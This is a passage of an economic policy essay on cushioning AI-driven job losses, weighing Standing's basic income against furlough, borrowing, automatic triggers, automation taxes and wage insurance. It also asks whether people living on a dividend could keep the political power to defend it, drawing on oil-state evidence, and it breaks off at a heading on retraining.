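On 20 March 2020 the British government announced a furlough scheme that paid 80 per cent of the wages of staff whom employers could not use, up to £2,500 a month. Employers could claim from 20 April. The scheme ran until September 2021, covered 11.7 million jobs in total and cost about £70 billion. It worked because employers already reported every employee's pay to the tax authority. On the day it announced furlough, the government also promised to raise Universal Credit by £20 a week. Raising an existing payment was quicker than creating a new one, and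 the increase took effect 17 days later.

Standing opposed furlough, objecting that it paid companies for wages they could have afforded themselves. He cited Bet365, a betting firm whose chief executive had received £300 million in 2019. He also asked why anyone getting 80 per cent of her old wage for doing nothing would move to a firm that paid 70 per cent. In *Are job furlough schemes worsening the pandemic slump*, he argued that governments should have spread the money across everybody. He added that retraining is of much use only when jobs are plentiful, and otherwise just helps people with more training push out people with less.

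A stronger objection to using furlough for AI job losses is that the workers would have no jobs to return to. A furloughed waiter could go back when the restaurant reopened, but an insurer that has automated its claims department no longer needs its claims staff. Kaminska (2026), in a column for the *Telegraph*, suggests an "AI furlough" in which a company that replaces workers with AI must give them shares that pay long-term dividends, in proportion to their old salaries. This would cost taxpayers nothing. But workers would get no income if the company paid no dividends, and a graduate the company never hired would get no shares.

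Iran has come closest to a nationwide basic income. Its parliament passed a law in January 2010 to cut subsidies on fuel, electricity and bread, and the government spent most of the year signing up households for cash payments. It deposited the first payments in their bank accounts before raising prices in December, but households could withdraw the money only when prices rose. Almost everyone was soon entitled to 455,000 rials a month, worth about $45 at the time. The payments came to more than a quarter of the median household's income.

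Iran's government did not raise the payment as prices rose. Higher fuel prices, international sanctions and a collapsing currency roughly tripled prices by 2016, so the payment then bought about a third of what it had at the start. The government also raised less from the higher fuel prices than it spent on the payments. Standing reports that inequality fell considerably between 2010 and 2016. Even so, a payment that loses two-thirds of its value in six years is poor protection for someone who has permanently lost her wage.

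### Standing's emergency schemes

Standing proposes an emergency basic income for sudden crises. Basic Income Earth Network's *Dr. Guy Standing on Emergency Based Basic Income* (2025) presents it as a way to recover from natural disasters, wars and economic collapse. *Emergency Basic Income during the Pandemic* (2020) similarly proposed a monthly payment to every resident for as long as the crisis lasted, partly because it would be immediate and easy to adjust.

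*Recovery Dividends* is his most detailed version. Everyone living in the Palestinian territories except Israeli settlers would get a monthly payment for at least two years, with a review after 18 months. He suggests $150 per adult, a little under half the average income in the West Bank, and $100 per child. An independent body would hold the money, and donors would pay into it every three months to reduce the risk of corruption.

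Standing puts the gross cost for Gaza at $5 billion a year. That looks too high, because paying the full adult rate to all two million people there would cost only $3.6 billion. Administration and supplements for disabled people would have to account for the remaining $1.4 billion.

Standing also proposes ways to limit inflation. Aid agencies would keep giving out food for the first few months, then sell it at market prices so that local farmers had a reason to grow more. Rent controls would stop landlords from taking the money through higher rents. He reports that the price of staple foods fell in his Indian pilot because farmers who knew their neighbours could pay bought more seed and fertiliser.

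Foreign donors would pay for Standing's scheme in Gaza, whereas Britain would have to find the money itself. But a country where AI had taken over the work would still be producing goods, which Gaza lacks.

Even in an emergency, Standing likes to test first. He would start with a four-month pilot for 10,000 people, costing $5 million, and advises, "Make haste, slowly". During the pandemic he asked the British government to try several versions of a basic income in a few places for a year and then evaluate them. If a government on the abrupt path did the same, about half of the jobs would disappear before it saw the results, so it would have to run its pilots before the job losses began.

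### Borrowing until the revenue arrives

Replacing 60 per cent of the lost wages for five years would raise a country's debt by about 18 per cent of annual output, before interest. The British and American governments paid less than 1 per cent on average to borrow for ten years in 2020, but between 4 and 5 per cent in 2025, and borrowing is still expensive in 2026. Interest on the extra debt would cost Britain about £5 billion a year at 1 per cent and about £27 billion at 5 per cent, which would be painful but manageable.

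Borrowing for the universal payment would be far riskier. If the government taxed none of it back, five years of payments would add 100 per cent of output to the debt. Dynan and colleagues put American federal debt at 101 per cent of output in 2026, so the debt would roughly double, and lenders would probably demand higher interest long before then.

The usual argument for borrowing is that AI will make the country richer, so future taxes can repay the debt, but this depends on who receives the extra income. In the worst of the four scenarios, AI raises output by 9 per cent after ten years and 35 per cent after thirty, and all of the gain goes to wealthy owners of capital. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect only about 15 per cent of it, because American law taxes capital lightly. The extra revenue would be about 1.2 per cent of output after ten years and 3.9 per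 cent after thirty, so it would take almost three decades to cover even the wage replacement. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, the revenue would nearly cover it after ten years. A government that borrowed in the meantime would therefore need to pass the higher tax at the same time as the payment, while the public still felt the emergency.

### Creating money

A central bank could also create the money. *Recovery Dividends* opens with John Maynard Keynes's 1942 remark that "Anything we can actually do, we can afford." Keynes meant that the limit is what a country can produce. New money becomes inflationary when it pushes spending above that limit.

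Abrupt displacement could leave spending well below what the country can produce. If displaced workers used to spend all of their wages, worth 6 per cent of output, and the owners who now receive that income spend only a fifth of it, spending falls by 4.8 per cent of output, although the country can produce as much as before. Dynan and colleagues warn that demand could stay too low if income shifts to wealthy people, who save more. Creating money worth 3.6 per cent of output for the displaced workers would fill most of the gap in spending. Creating 20 per cent for everyone would add more than twice the missing amount even if people spent only half, and prices would rise.

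The safe amount would be smaller in practice, because people would not spread their spending evenly across goods and services. AI can draft a contract cheaply, but it cannot quickly build flats or grow wheat, so rents and food prices could rise while the price of legal advice fell. Creating money is hard to stop, and it saves less than it appears to because central banks usually pay interest on the money they create. American inflation reached 9 per cent in June 2022 after two years of generous payments and easy money, although energy prices and disrupted supply chains were partly responsible.

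### Payments that start automatically

Legislators could agree on the payment before anyone needs it and tie its start to economic statistics. *AI Is Moving Fast* lists three possible triggers for Bores's AI dividend: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling pay in affected industries, and rapid productivity growth without job growth.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* likewise includes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption passes set thresholds. The support would end when conditions stabilised, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Dynan and colleagues suggest that persistent unemployment could trigger help for displaced workers, and that a rise in the proportion of income going to capital could trigger public purchases of shares. A fund that waited for that rise would buy after share prices had gone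 up. Bores would avoid this with warrants, which give the government the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If the fixed price is $300, the public gains $200 a share when the shares reach $500, but nothing if they never pass $300.

A bill by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee applies the idea to taxes. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that large AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever raised more, and that the rates would climb once unemployment passed 5 per cent. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction and care. At the starting rate of 3 per cent, AI revenue of $100 billion would yield $3 billion, or less than $200 for each of the 16 million people who would lose their jobs on the abrupt path, so the rate would have to rise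 far higher.

Agreeing in advance also has a political advantage. Marinescu told Fortune that nobody knows exactly who will benefit from AI yet, but that the winners may later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems.

Choosing the indicator for the trigger is harder. The unemployment rate misses people who stop looking for work, which is how it could fall in November 2026 while employers were cutting jobs. The share of people in the workforce falls when a large generation retires. The labour share can fall when profits boom, even if nobody has lost a job, and it often rises early in a recession because profits fall faster than wages. If AI displaced millions of people during a slump, a labour-share trigger might not activate for the first year.

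The economist Claudia Sahm devised a rule in 2019 for starting payments early in a recession. Payments would start when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. On the abrupt path, with 670,000 Americans losing their jobs each month and looking for new ones, they would start within about three months. On the gradual path, unemployment would rise by slightly less than half a point a year, so they would never start. The rule can also give a false alarm, as it did in the summer of 2024.

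Triggers that require proof that AI caused the job losses would be worse. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects that OpenAI's package for "industry-specific displacement" resembles Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade, whose eligibility rules were too strict. The cause does not matter for a basic income, because people would need the money just as much if a pandemic had triggered the payment.

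A sliding scale would avoid much of the difficulty. Britain could, for example, pay everyone £5 a week, plus £15 for every percentage point by which the working-age employment rate fell below today's 75 per cent. On the abrupt path, the rate would fall to 67.5 per cent and the payment would reach about £118 a week. On the gradual path, the weekly payment would rise by less than £6 each year. A payment of £118 would cost about 14 per cent of output, so the law would also have to raise taxes on capital and on people still in work as the payment rose.

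### What to prepare now

The cheapest preparation is a complete list of residents and a way to pay each of them. Britain has no population register, but its tax, pension and child benefit records cover most people. A government would also use the list in the next pandemic. A rule that triggers payments costs nothing until it takes effect. If a false alarm set off payments of £50 a week to everyone for three months, they would cost about £45 billion, or 1.5 per cent of output, and the government could tax some of that back.

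Keeping a small payment running would ensure that the system worked. Paying everyone £5 a week would cost £18 billion a year before tax. Replacing the tax-free allowance with a payment of about £48 a week, as Standing has suggested, would serve the same purpose at a much lower net cost.

Little of this would be wasted if displacement were gradual. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* (2025) argues for flexible support because nobody knows whether AI will cause brief unemployment or a lasting shortage of jobs. Dynan and colleagues think the cost of such insurance "might not be large", though they do not estimate it, and they point out that trade and other technologies will keep displacing people anyway. Money saved in a commons fund would be more useful if displacement were gradual than if it were abrupt. But Bores's warrants might expire worthless, and the public would then have lost whatever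 the government gave the companies in exchange for them.

Starting at full scale would be wasteful. A government that introduced the universal payment now, without taxing it back, would spend about a tenth of output every year on people who still had their jobs. Growiec and colleagues warn that a basic income is expensive and might reduce productivity and the supply of labour. Those reductions would matter much more while employers still wanted most of their workers. Introducing the payment now would also use up borrowing capacity that the government would need if the jobs did disappear.

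## Would people who live on a dividend have the power to keep it?

People who live on a dividend would probably have the power to keep it while most adults still had jobs, because employers and governments would still need them. Under full automation, they would have to rely on votes, courts and whatever they already owned in common. The history of countries that depend on oil revenue suggests that these institutions work best where they were strong before the money arrived.

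### The power to say no

Standing defends a basic income partly because it would make people freer. He particularly values republican freedom, which a person has when nobody holds unaccountable power over her. A cleaner whose manager can sack her whenever he likes lacks this freedom even if he treats her kindly and never sacks her, because she has to stay on his good side. In *From forced labour to creative work*, an interview recorded in 2019, Standing told Tazzioli that a basic income gives vulnerable people "a greater ability to say no".

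He also argued there that a right to work means little unless people can refuse a job they don't want. Some socialists reach a similar conclusion from Marx. *Debating Basic Income* (2017), an essay in the journal *Catalyst*, points out that workers can choose between employers but must work for one of them, because they have nothing else to live on. Marx used the term "double freedom" for this freedom to take any job or go hungry.

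A payment can help even if nobody could live on it. Standing (2015) reports in *Why Basic Income's Emancipatory Value Exceeds Its Monetary Value* that the payments in his Indian pilot covered about a third of subsistence but did much more good than he had expected. He thinks this is because poor villagers are short of cash as well as income. A woman with a little cash of her own, for example, does not have to borrow on a moneylender's terms.

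Jubb (2008) argues in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power* that people in a market are safe from domination if they can leave it altogether or have enough market power inside it. A programmer whom five companies want to hire can stand up to her boss without a basic income. Most people could not leave the labour market on a basic income of £130 a week, so if they left a job they would rely on the payment to get by for a while and on the prospect of another job, which AI threatens.

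### A cleaner and a machine

Suppose a company would have to pay an agency £480 a week to replace its office cleaner, so it will pay up to £480 to keep her. She has no savings and would accept £300 rather than lose the job. If they settle halfway, she earns £390. A basic income of £130 a week lets her hold out for at least £380, and the halfway wage rises to £430. The company pays her £40 more because she can afford to leave and it would have to replace her.

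Then another firm starts renting out cleaning robots for £250 a week. The company will no longer pay a person more than £250, and the cleaner won't work for less than £380. She can refuse the job as easily as before, but the company loses nothing when she does, because it can rent a robot instead.

A company may not even have to rent a robot, because a manager who can mention the rental price is already in a strong bargaining position. The option of using machines also weakens strikes. If forty cleaners walk out of a hospital, the managers have to negotiate within days, unless machines can clean the wards.

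Workers' bargaining power might grow before it shrinks. A claims handler whose one remaining task is something AI cannot yet do is very hard to replace, and she could use a basic income to bargain for much higher pay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. Workers could then feel most secure shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

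Standing expects plenty of work to remain, and told Tazzioli that it would include caring for each other and for the environment. He is probably right, but work gives people leverage only if somebody would pay to avoid losing it. A woman who looks after her frail father can't threaten to stop in order to get a bigger dividend, because her father, not the government, would suffer.

### The freedom that survives

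The cleaner without a job has lost her leverage but not all of her freedom. She still gets £130 a week whether or not anyone needs her work, and no official can stop it because she missed an appointment. Because the payment goes to individuals, she has money that a violent partner does not control. If she left with two children, she would take about £260 a week with her, which might not cover the rent on a flat but could pay for the first weeks away. She can also turn down a job with a bullying manager. A means-tested benefit of the same size would free her less, because of the burdens of claiming it, as Standing argues in *Basic income and the three varieties of freedom*.

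But republican freedom means freedom from every unaccountable power, and the cleaner now depends on whoever pays the dividend. An article on openDemocracy explains that earlier republicans thought people were vulnerable to interference unless they had property to live on. Unlike a farmer who could live off his own land whatever the government thought of him, the cleaner needs the government to keep paying in order to eat.

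Bryson objected in 2025 that if a government decided it could no longer afford to keep everyone alive, it could "just cut off the spigot". A cleaner who loses her job can look for another employer, but if her government stops paying a dividend, she can't apply to another government for one. Bryson also fears that tyrants will see people with no place in the economy as expendable, and she suspects that some technologists like basic income because they don't think most people's efforts are worth much.

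The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *A Republican Right to a Basic Income?* (2007) that if everybody has a right to the payment, the people who rely on it are not a separate class who depend on the goodwill of others. This protects them against contempt and against officials who pick on particular claimants. Whether it also protects them against a government that wants to cut everyone's payment depends on how much the government needs the people who rely on it.

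### Governments that need neither workers nor taxes

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people both because people vote and protest and because governments have always needed them to work, pay taxes, run offices and fight wars. A government that needs skilled workers, for instance, has a reason to build schools. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because no society has existed without it.

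AI could gradually end the government's dependence on its citizens, without a coup or a machine rebellion. Companies would replace their staff, the government would raise more of its money from AI profits, and software would take over from clerks and eventually from police officers. Elections would continue, but each year the government would have a little less to lose by ignoring voters.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than others for their citizens. In their view, powerful organisations care about ordinary people only because people make them money or can threaten their hold on power. They suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which was 11.5 per cent in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies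 about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The closer a country's corporate tax share gets to those levels, the less its government depends on its people's work.

This is a problem for supporters of a dividend. Revenue from wage taxes falls first as work disappears, and each move to another source of revenue makes the government less dependent on workers. A consumption tax would not restore that dependence. The cleaner would pay it when she shopped, but the government would only be recovering part of the dividend it had paid her, and it would save more by not paying her at all.

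Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if the government shares out the income from AI, it gains influence over people while they lose their economic influence over it. People would have to trust the government more, even though it had less reason to listen to them.

People could lose influence without getting poorer. Suppose wages are 60 per cent of output. AI then triples output and eliminates wages, and the government pays out a fifth of output as a dividend. A fifth of the new output equals 60 per cent of the old, so people living on the dividend can together buy as much as workers could before. But their spending now directs only a fifth of the economy, instead of three-fifths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and a dividend that looks generous no longer covers food and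 heating.

Competition between countries could also reduce the payment. Drago and Laine fear that a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income would fall behind countries that let theirs keep the money.

All of these arguments concern incentives, but governments do not act on incentives alone. In another chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, though they expect incentives to outweigh this in the long run. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios and notes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well so far, so it is not the weakest part of the argument.

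Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most British pensioners do no paid work, and the government could save a lot of money by spending less on them. But from 2011 ministers promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 per cent. The same governments froze most working-age benefits for four years from 2016. Pensioners did better because there are so many of them and they vote. They also have allies whom displaced workers might lack, since workers expect to be old one day and many have parents who already are. But under full automation, neither pensioners nor their allies would have work to withhold.

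### Evidence from oil states

Oil-dependent countries are the closest test of these fears, because their governments get most of their money without taxing many people. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed the research and found strong evidence that oil keeps dictatorships in power. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960.

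The timing suggests that oil's effect on democracy depends on who controls the money. Until 1979, dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. During the 1970s, many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to collect the rent themselves. After 1979, dictatorships without oil were almost three times as likely to become democracies as those with it.

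Other researchers dispute the link. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used records going back to 1800 and found no systematic tendency for oil to keep countries undemocratic. Andersen and Ross replied that averaging over two centuries hides an effect that began only after governments took control of their oil. When they allowed for a break around 1980, Haber and Menaldo's result no longer held. Critics have a stronger case about short-term changes, since a sudden rise in oil income does not seem to make a country less democratic within a few years.

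An experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia tested the part of the argument about taxes. Ross reports that villagers who went through an exercise about taxation kept a closer watch on officials afterwards, while villagers whose exercise concerned a windfall did not. People seem to care more about public money when they feel it is theirs. Standing could use this finding to support his case, because someone who gets a dividend every month would notice if it shrank, whereas few people notice when a ministry wastes oil money.

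Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, and others find no effect. A few suggest that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and damages poorer ones with weaker institutions. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Britain is more like Norway in this respect than like Saudi Arabia, though Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy Norway.

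Evidence from oil states could understate the danger from AI. Those states still need people to staff their ministries and security forces, and their rulers know that the oil will run out. A government funded by AI might have neither constraint. But the evidence could also overstate the danger for established democracies, because most of it comes from countries whose rulers never had to win a fair election.

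Dictators differ greatly in how much they give their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each received just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a ruler who had taken power in the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

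Eibl and Hertog argue that the Omani elite used welfare to reduce support for an organised movement that wanted to overthrow it. They then compared oil states around the world and found that, fifteen years after such a movement had appeared, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without one. They did not expect a lasting effect from brief protests or from movements that only wanted independence for one region.

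People can win support from a ruler who doesn't need their labour if they can organise against him. Standing makes a similar political case for a basic income. He warned in 2025 that people will keep drifting towards far-right populism unless governments give the precariat basic security. A politician who fears losing office therefore has a reason to pay people whose work nobody needs.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would last. AI surveillance could detect an opposition movement early, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. A ruler who pays people out of fear can stop when the fear passes. Eibl and Hertog's work suggests the payments might continue anyway. Welfare systems tend to survive once they exist, partly because cutting them gives the opposition something to unite around.

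### Who owns the machines?

Socialist critics object that even a secure dividend would leave the most important decisions to private owners. Harris (2023), in *Critical theory and universal basic income*, accepts that a basic income would reduce inequality and improve health, but argues that it could unintentionally help capitalism survive. The owners of AI would still decide what to automate, what their systems do and where to build. If the government tried to raise the levy that funds the dividend, the owners could threaten to invest elsewhere, while people living on the dividend would have nothing comparable to withhold.

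When Tazzioli asked whether a basic income would preserve the class system, Standing answered that no policy can fully emancipate people by itself, and challenged his critics to name one that does more. That is a good answer for an agency worker who can use the payment to hold out for a better job, but a weaker one for someone no agency wants to hire.

Other republican theorists would rather give employees a say in how their company is run than rely on employees' ability to quit. *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control* contrasts this view with Pettit's. But board seats for employees give no say to people who are not employees. Under full automation, those people could control companies only through ownership or the law.

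A commons fund would give the public some ownership, but little control if it held only foreign shares, as Standing proposes. Such a fund would have no say in how a British insurer used its AI systems. Voting stakes of the kind Sanders wants would give the public more control. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine suggest public stakes in highly automated companies, with a rule that a fixed percentage goes directly to citizens. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so that people remain the ultimate owners. But they think laws and institutions alone "won't be stable", and they want technology that keeps people economically useful for as long as possible.

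### Protecting the payment

Standing's first protection is to make the payment a legal right, so that people can go to court if the government fails to pay them. This protects them well against officials but poorly against a government with a majority, because the British Parliament can repeal any law by a simple vote.

A constitution can offer more protection. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2010 that the constitution's protection of human dignity entitles everyone to a minimum to live on. In 2019 it struck down penalties that cut claimants' basic benefit by more than 30 per cent. No majority in the German parliament can remove the dignity principle. But the court left parliament to decide how much people need, and it still allowed some penalties.

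Drago and Laine would similarly have constitutions require governments to meet people's basic needs. How well this protected people would depend heavily on the wording. Alaska's constitution protects the fund but not the dividend, which is how the governor could halve it. A fixed sum would lose value to inflation, as Iran's did. A clause that gave residents a set percentage of national output would be harder to evade, though ministers could still argue about how to measure output. Even a perfect clause works only if the government obeys its judges, which Kulveit and colleagues think could become less certain.

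An independent fund depends less on the government's goodwill, but only for money it has already saved. Standing's fund would pay out most of its levies as they arrived, so the dividend would still depend on Parliament continuing to collect them, whoever managed the fund. Norway's fund already owns its assets, so a hostile government would have to take them openly, giving the public time to object.

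If everyone receives the same dividend, everyone has a reason to oppose cutting it. A government can cut a benefit that goes to one person in twenty without losing an election, but it would be more cautious about cutting a payment that goes to every voter. If the government recovered the payment by taxing wages, though, better-paid workers would lose money and might vote to shrink it. Under full automation, nearly everyone would want the dividend to rise. But without jobs they could not strike, so a government that stopped respecting elections would have little to fear from them.

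Standing's other protection is organisation. *A Precariat Charter* calls for freedom of association, due process for people who claim benefits, and a revival of deliberative democracy, in which citizens meet to discuss public decisions. He has also suggested that people who sign up for a basic income should make a moral commitment to vote and to attend at least one local political meeting a year, with no penalty for those who don't. Standing (2018) describes the precariat as a possible "transformative class" that could change society through its own demands, as well as a group that needs help. The Indian villages with their own organisation did better in some respects, which lends this view some support.

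Of all these protections, organisation depends least on anyone needing people's work. The movement that frightened Oman's rulers did not get its power from the labour market. But a movement's members must be able to meet, speak and recruit without a government using AI to stop them, so civil liberties and limits on surveillance would protect a dividend as much as any rule about the fund.

It also matters when people secure these protections. On both the gradual and the abrupt path, most workers keep their jobs, so they can strike and they pay most of the taxes. They also have good reason to worry about losing those jobs. They could demand a constitutional clause and a fund that owns its assets before they needed either. They would have time to do this on the gradual path, but on the abrupt path politicians would be busy finding money for the first payments.

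## Would other policies do better?

Several policies would give a displaced full-time worker more than Standing's basic income would and cost less, but most of them work only if employers still want to hire people. Under full automation, little would help except free public services and a share of the income from capital, which a basic income or universal basic capital could provide. A tax on automated tasks could instead slow displacement that has gone too far.

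The table compares the policies by how much lost income they replace, how soon they could start, what they cost, and whether they would still work under full automation. The figures are rough. They assume that Britain is on the abrupt path and that the worker earned the median of £810 a week.

| Policy | What the worker gets | Time to start | Yearly cost, as a share of output | Under full automation |
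|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income of £130 a week | £130 a week | Weeks, if the government has prepared | 14%, before taxing any back | Works if capital pays for it |
| Benefit worth 60% of the old wage | £486 a week | Weeks to months | 3.6% | Turns into a basic income |
| Wage insurance | £155 a week on top of a new job at £500 | Months | 0.5%, if half find such a job | No use |
| Retraining | Nothing until she finds a job | A year or more | 1%, once, at £10,000 each | Little use |
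| Guaranteed job at the minimum wage | £445 a week | Months | About 3% | Gives people something to do |
| Free basic services | About £12 a week on average | Months for buses, decades for homes | 2.3% | Works |
| Working week a tenth shorter | Keeps her job but loses £81 a week | A year or more | Almost nothing | No use |
| Tax on automated tasks | Nothing directly | A year or more | Raises about 2% | Slows nothing |

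### A tax on automation

When a company replaces a worker with AI, it keeps everything it saves on her wage but bears only part of the sales lost when she stops spending, because its rivals lose sales too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show how this can lead competing firms to automate more than is good for them as a group.

Suppose an industry has a great many identical firms. A task costs £100 when a person does it and £30 when AI does it, so a firm saves £70 by automating it. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of her wage through a new job or benefits, which leaves her £70 poorer. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses £35 of sales. The firm that replaced her bears only a tiny part of that loss.

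Automation also gets harder as a firm goes on, because firms automate the easy tasks first. Suppose fitting the next task into an AI system costs £1 more for each per cent of the workforce the firm has already replaced. A firm acting alone will continue until that cost reaches £70, when it has replaced 70 per cent of its workers. If all the firms decided together, they would also count the £35 of lost sales and stop at 35 per cent. Acting alone, they therefore automate at twice the efficient rate, as in the paper's own example. On these numbers, they make no more profit than if none of them had automated, because lost sales and fitting costs use up all their savings.

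The general formula for the gap between the two rates is

*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) ÷ *k*

Here *N* is the number of firms, *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder, and *ℓ* is the spending the industry loses for each automated task. That loss is *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*, where *w* is the wage, *η* is the share of the wage that a displaced worker recovers, and *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products. In the example *ℓ* is £35 and *k* is £100, so the gap is 35 percentage points. With seven firms it would be 30 points. A monopolist would have no gap, because it would bear all the lost sales.

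Better AI widens the gap. If an AI system produces more than the person it replaces, each firm automates further in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, but the firms cannot all gain market share at once.

A basic income does not appear in the formula. An insurer's customers would get £130 a week whether or not it replaced a claims handler, so their extra spending gives it no reason to keep her. If new firms can easily enter the industry, that spending may attract more of them, and more competition widens the gap. A tax on profits would not give the insurer a reason to keep her either. If replacing her raises its profit from £10 million to £12 million, a 50 per cent tax reduces those profits to £5 million and £6 million, so the insurer still earns more by replacing her.

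Replacing displaced workers' income narrows the gap because the money goes only to people who have lost their jobs. If they recovered 60 per cent of their wages, the lost sales would fall from £35 to £20 a task and the efficient rate would rise to 50 per cent. Firms would still automate 70 per cent of their tasks, so the gap would narrow only because automation did less harm.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that other firms lose as a result, or *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). In the example, the tax is about £35, which halves the saving from automation, so firms stop automating at 35 per cent of tasks. An insurer that replaced a clerk on £30,000 a year would pay about £10,500 a year in tax.

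Scott Santens, an American campaigner for basic income, objects in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the paper assumes its conclusion by treating a basic income as a sum that changes nobody's behaviour. He argues that a secure income would let displaced workers retrain, start businesses or wait for better jobs, which would raise *η*. But people earn nothing while they wait for a better job, so *η* could rise or fall. His case is stronger if a tax on wages funds the basic income. A worker who pays an extra 17 pence in the pound loses only 83 pence for every pound of wages when she loses her job. The government then has to replace the lost tax, ideally from people who would not have spent the money.

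Santens also doesn't want to slow automation. He would tax it to fund a dividend that rises as machines do more of the work, and Standing would probably agree.

The model is very simple, with one industry, one period and identical firms. In the basic version, wages never change and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The gap narrows but remains when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let wages fall. Spending by owners also narrows it, but would close it only if they spent all their profits in the industry.

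The paper argues that a model with several industries would show a bigger problem, because layoffs in one reduce sales in all of them. But other people receive the money that companies save, for example the builders of data centres. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds, using a rough measure for the United States, that gains in demand offset most of the loss from workers exposed to automation. The trap is also partly a fall in prices. In the basic model, firms sell the same quantity of goods however many workers they replace, and prices fall until everything sells, so customers lose less than the fall in sales revenue suggests.

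Falling profits during mass layoffs would be good evidence that the trap is real. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement has not been large or fast enough to cause this, and they describe a vulnerability rather than a crisis that has already begun.

To introduce the tax, a government would have to decide how to count automated tasks. Payroll and purchasing records might show that an insurer had replaced 500 claims handlers with AI, but not how many a new insurer would have hired without AI. South Korea's so-called robot tax avoided the problem by cutting a tax credit for companies that invest in automation. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that this may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. A country that acted alone might also push automated work abroad.

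On the abrupt path, a tax of 35 per cent of the lost wages would raise about 2.1 per cent of output. That would give everyone £17 a week, or cover more than half the cost of replacing 60 per cent of displaced workers' wages. But if the government replaced 60 per cent of their wages, the right tax rate would fall to 20 per cent and the revenue to 1.2 per cent of output. Taxing AI could also reduce output. In one of Wossnig's simulations, AI companies supply less as a levy on their services rises, and output falls to about 78 per cent of its level without the levy.

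The automation tax has no purpose if AI can do every task so cheaply that firms as a group would do best by replacing all their workers, because there is then no excess automation to prevent.

### Wage insurance and longer benefits

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when people take a job that pays less than the one they lost. Until 2022 the United States offered it to workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It covered half the drop in pay for up to two years.

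In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers just over 50, who qualified for wage insurance, with those just under, using data on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Other rules, such as those for disability insurance, also change at 50, so they made the same comparison among workers whose applications the government had rejected. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. In four years they earned over $18,000 more than those just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. The scheme paid for itself because people went back to work about three months sooner, paid more tax and claimed less unemployment benefit.

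Wage insurance schemes in Canada and Germany did much less, partly because few people used them. Canada's required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Third Way, an American think tank, now wants a federal scheme for workers in mid-career or later.

The American results come from workers who could find another job. If a 55-year-old clerk on £810 a week took a job at £500, a similar scheme would add £155 a week for two years. If nobody hired her, she would get nothing. Hyman and colleagues warn that their estimate leaves out wider effects on the labour market, which would matter if the scheme covered many more people. On the abrupt path, for example, the clerk would compete with millions of others for the same vacancies.

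Unemployment benefit helps people who have no new job, but the usual worry is that longer benefits discourage them from looking for one. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that people search harder as their benefits run out, but also research showing that benefits should be more generous when jobs are scarce. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) notes that longer benefits did little to discourage job searches in the American recession after 2007 and in the pandemic. *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, by the American workers' rights group NELP, estimates that each dollar of benefit generates nearly two dollars of local economic activity.

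American unemployment insurance would need repairs before it could cope with mass displacement. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims did not rise when unemployment did in 2026. NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) urges Congress to reform the system instead of adding a patchwork of new programmes, as it did in the pandemic.

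A benefit based on old wages also becomes harder to defend over time. After five years, it would be hard to explain why a former tax adviser should get more than seven times as much as a former courier. Anthropic suggests that benefits should converge on a common floor if unemployment passed its historical peaks. For people without work, that would be close to what Standing proposes.

### Retraining

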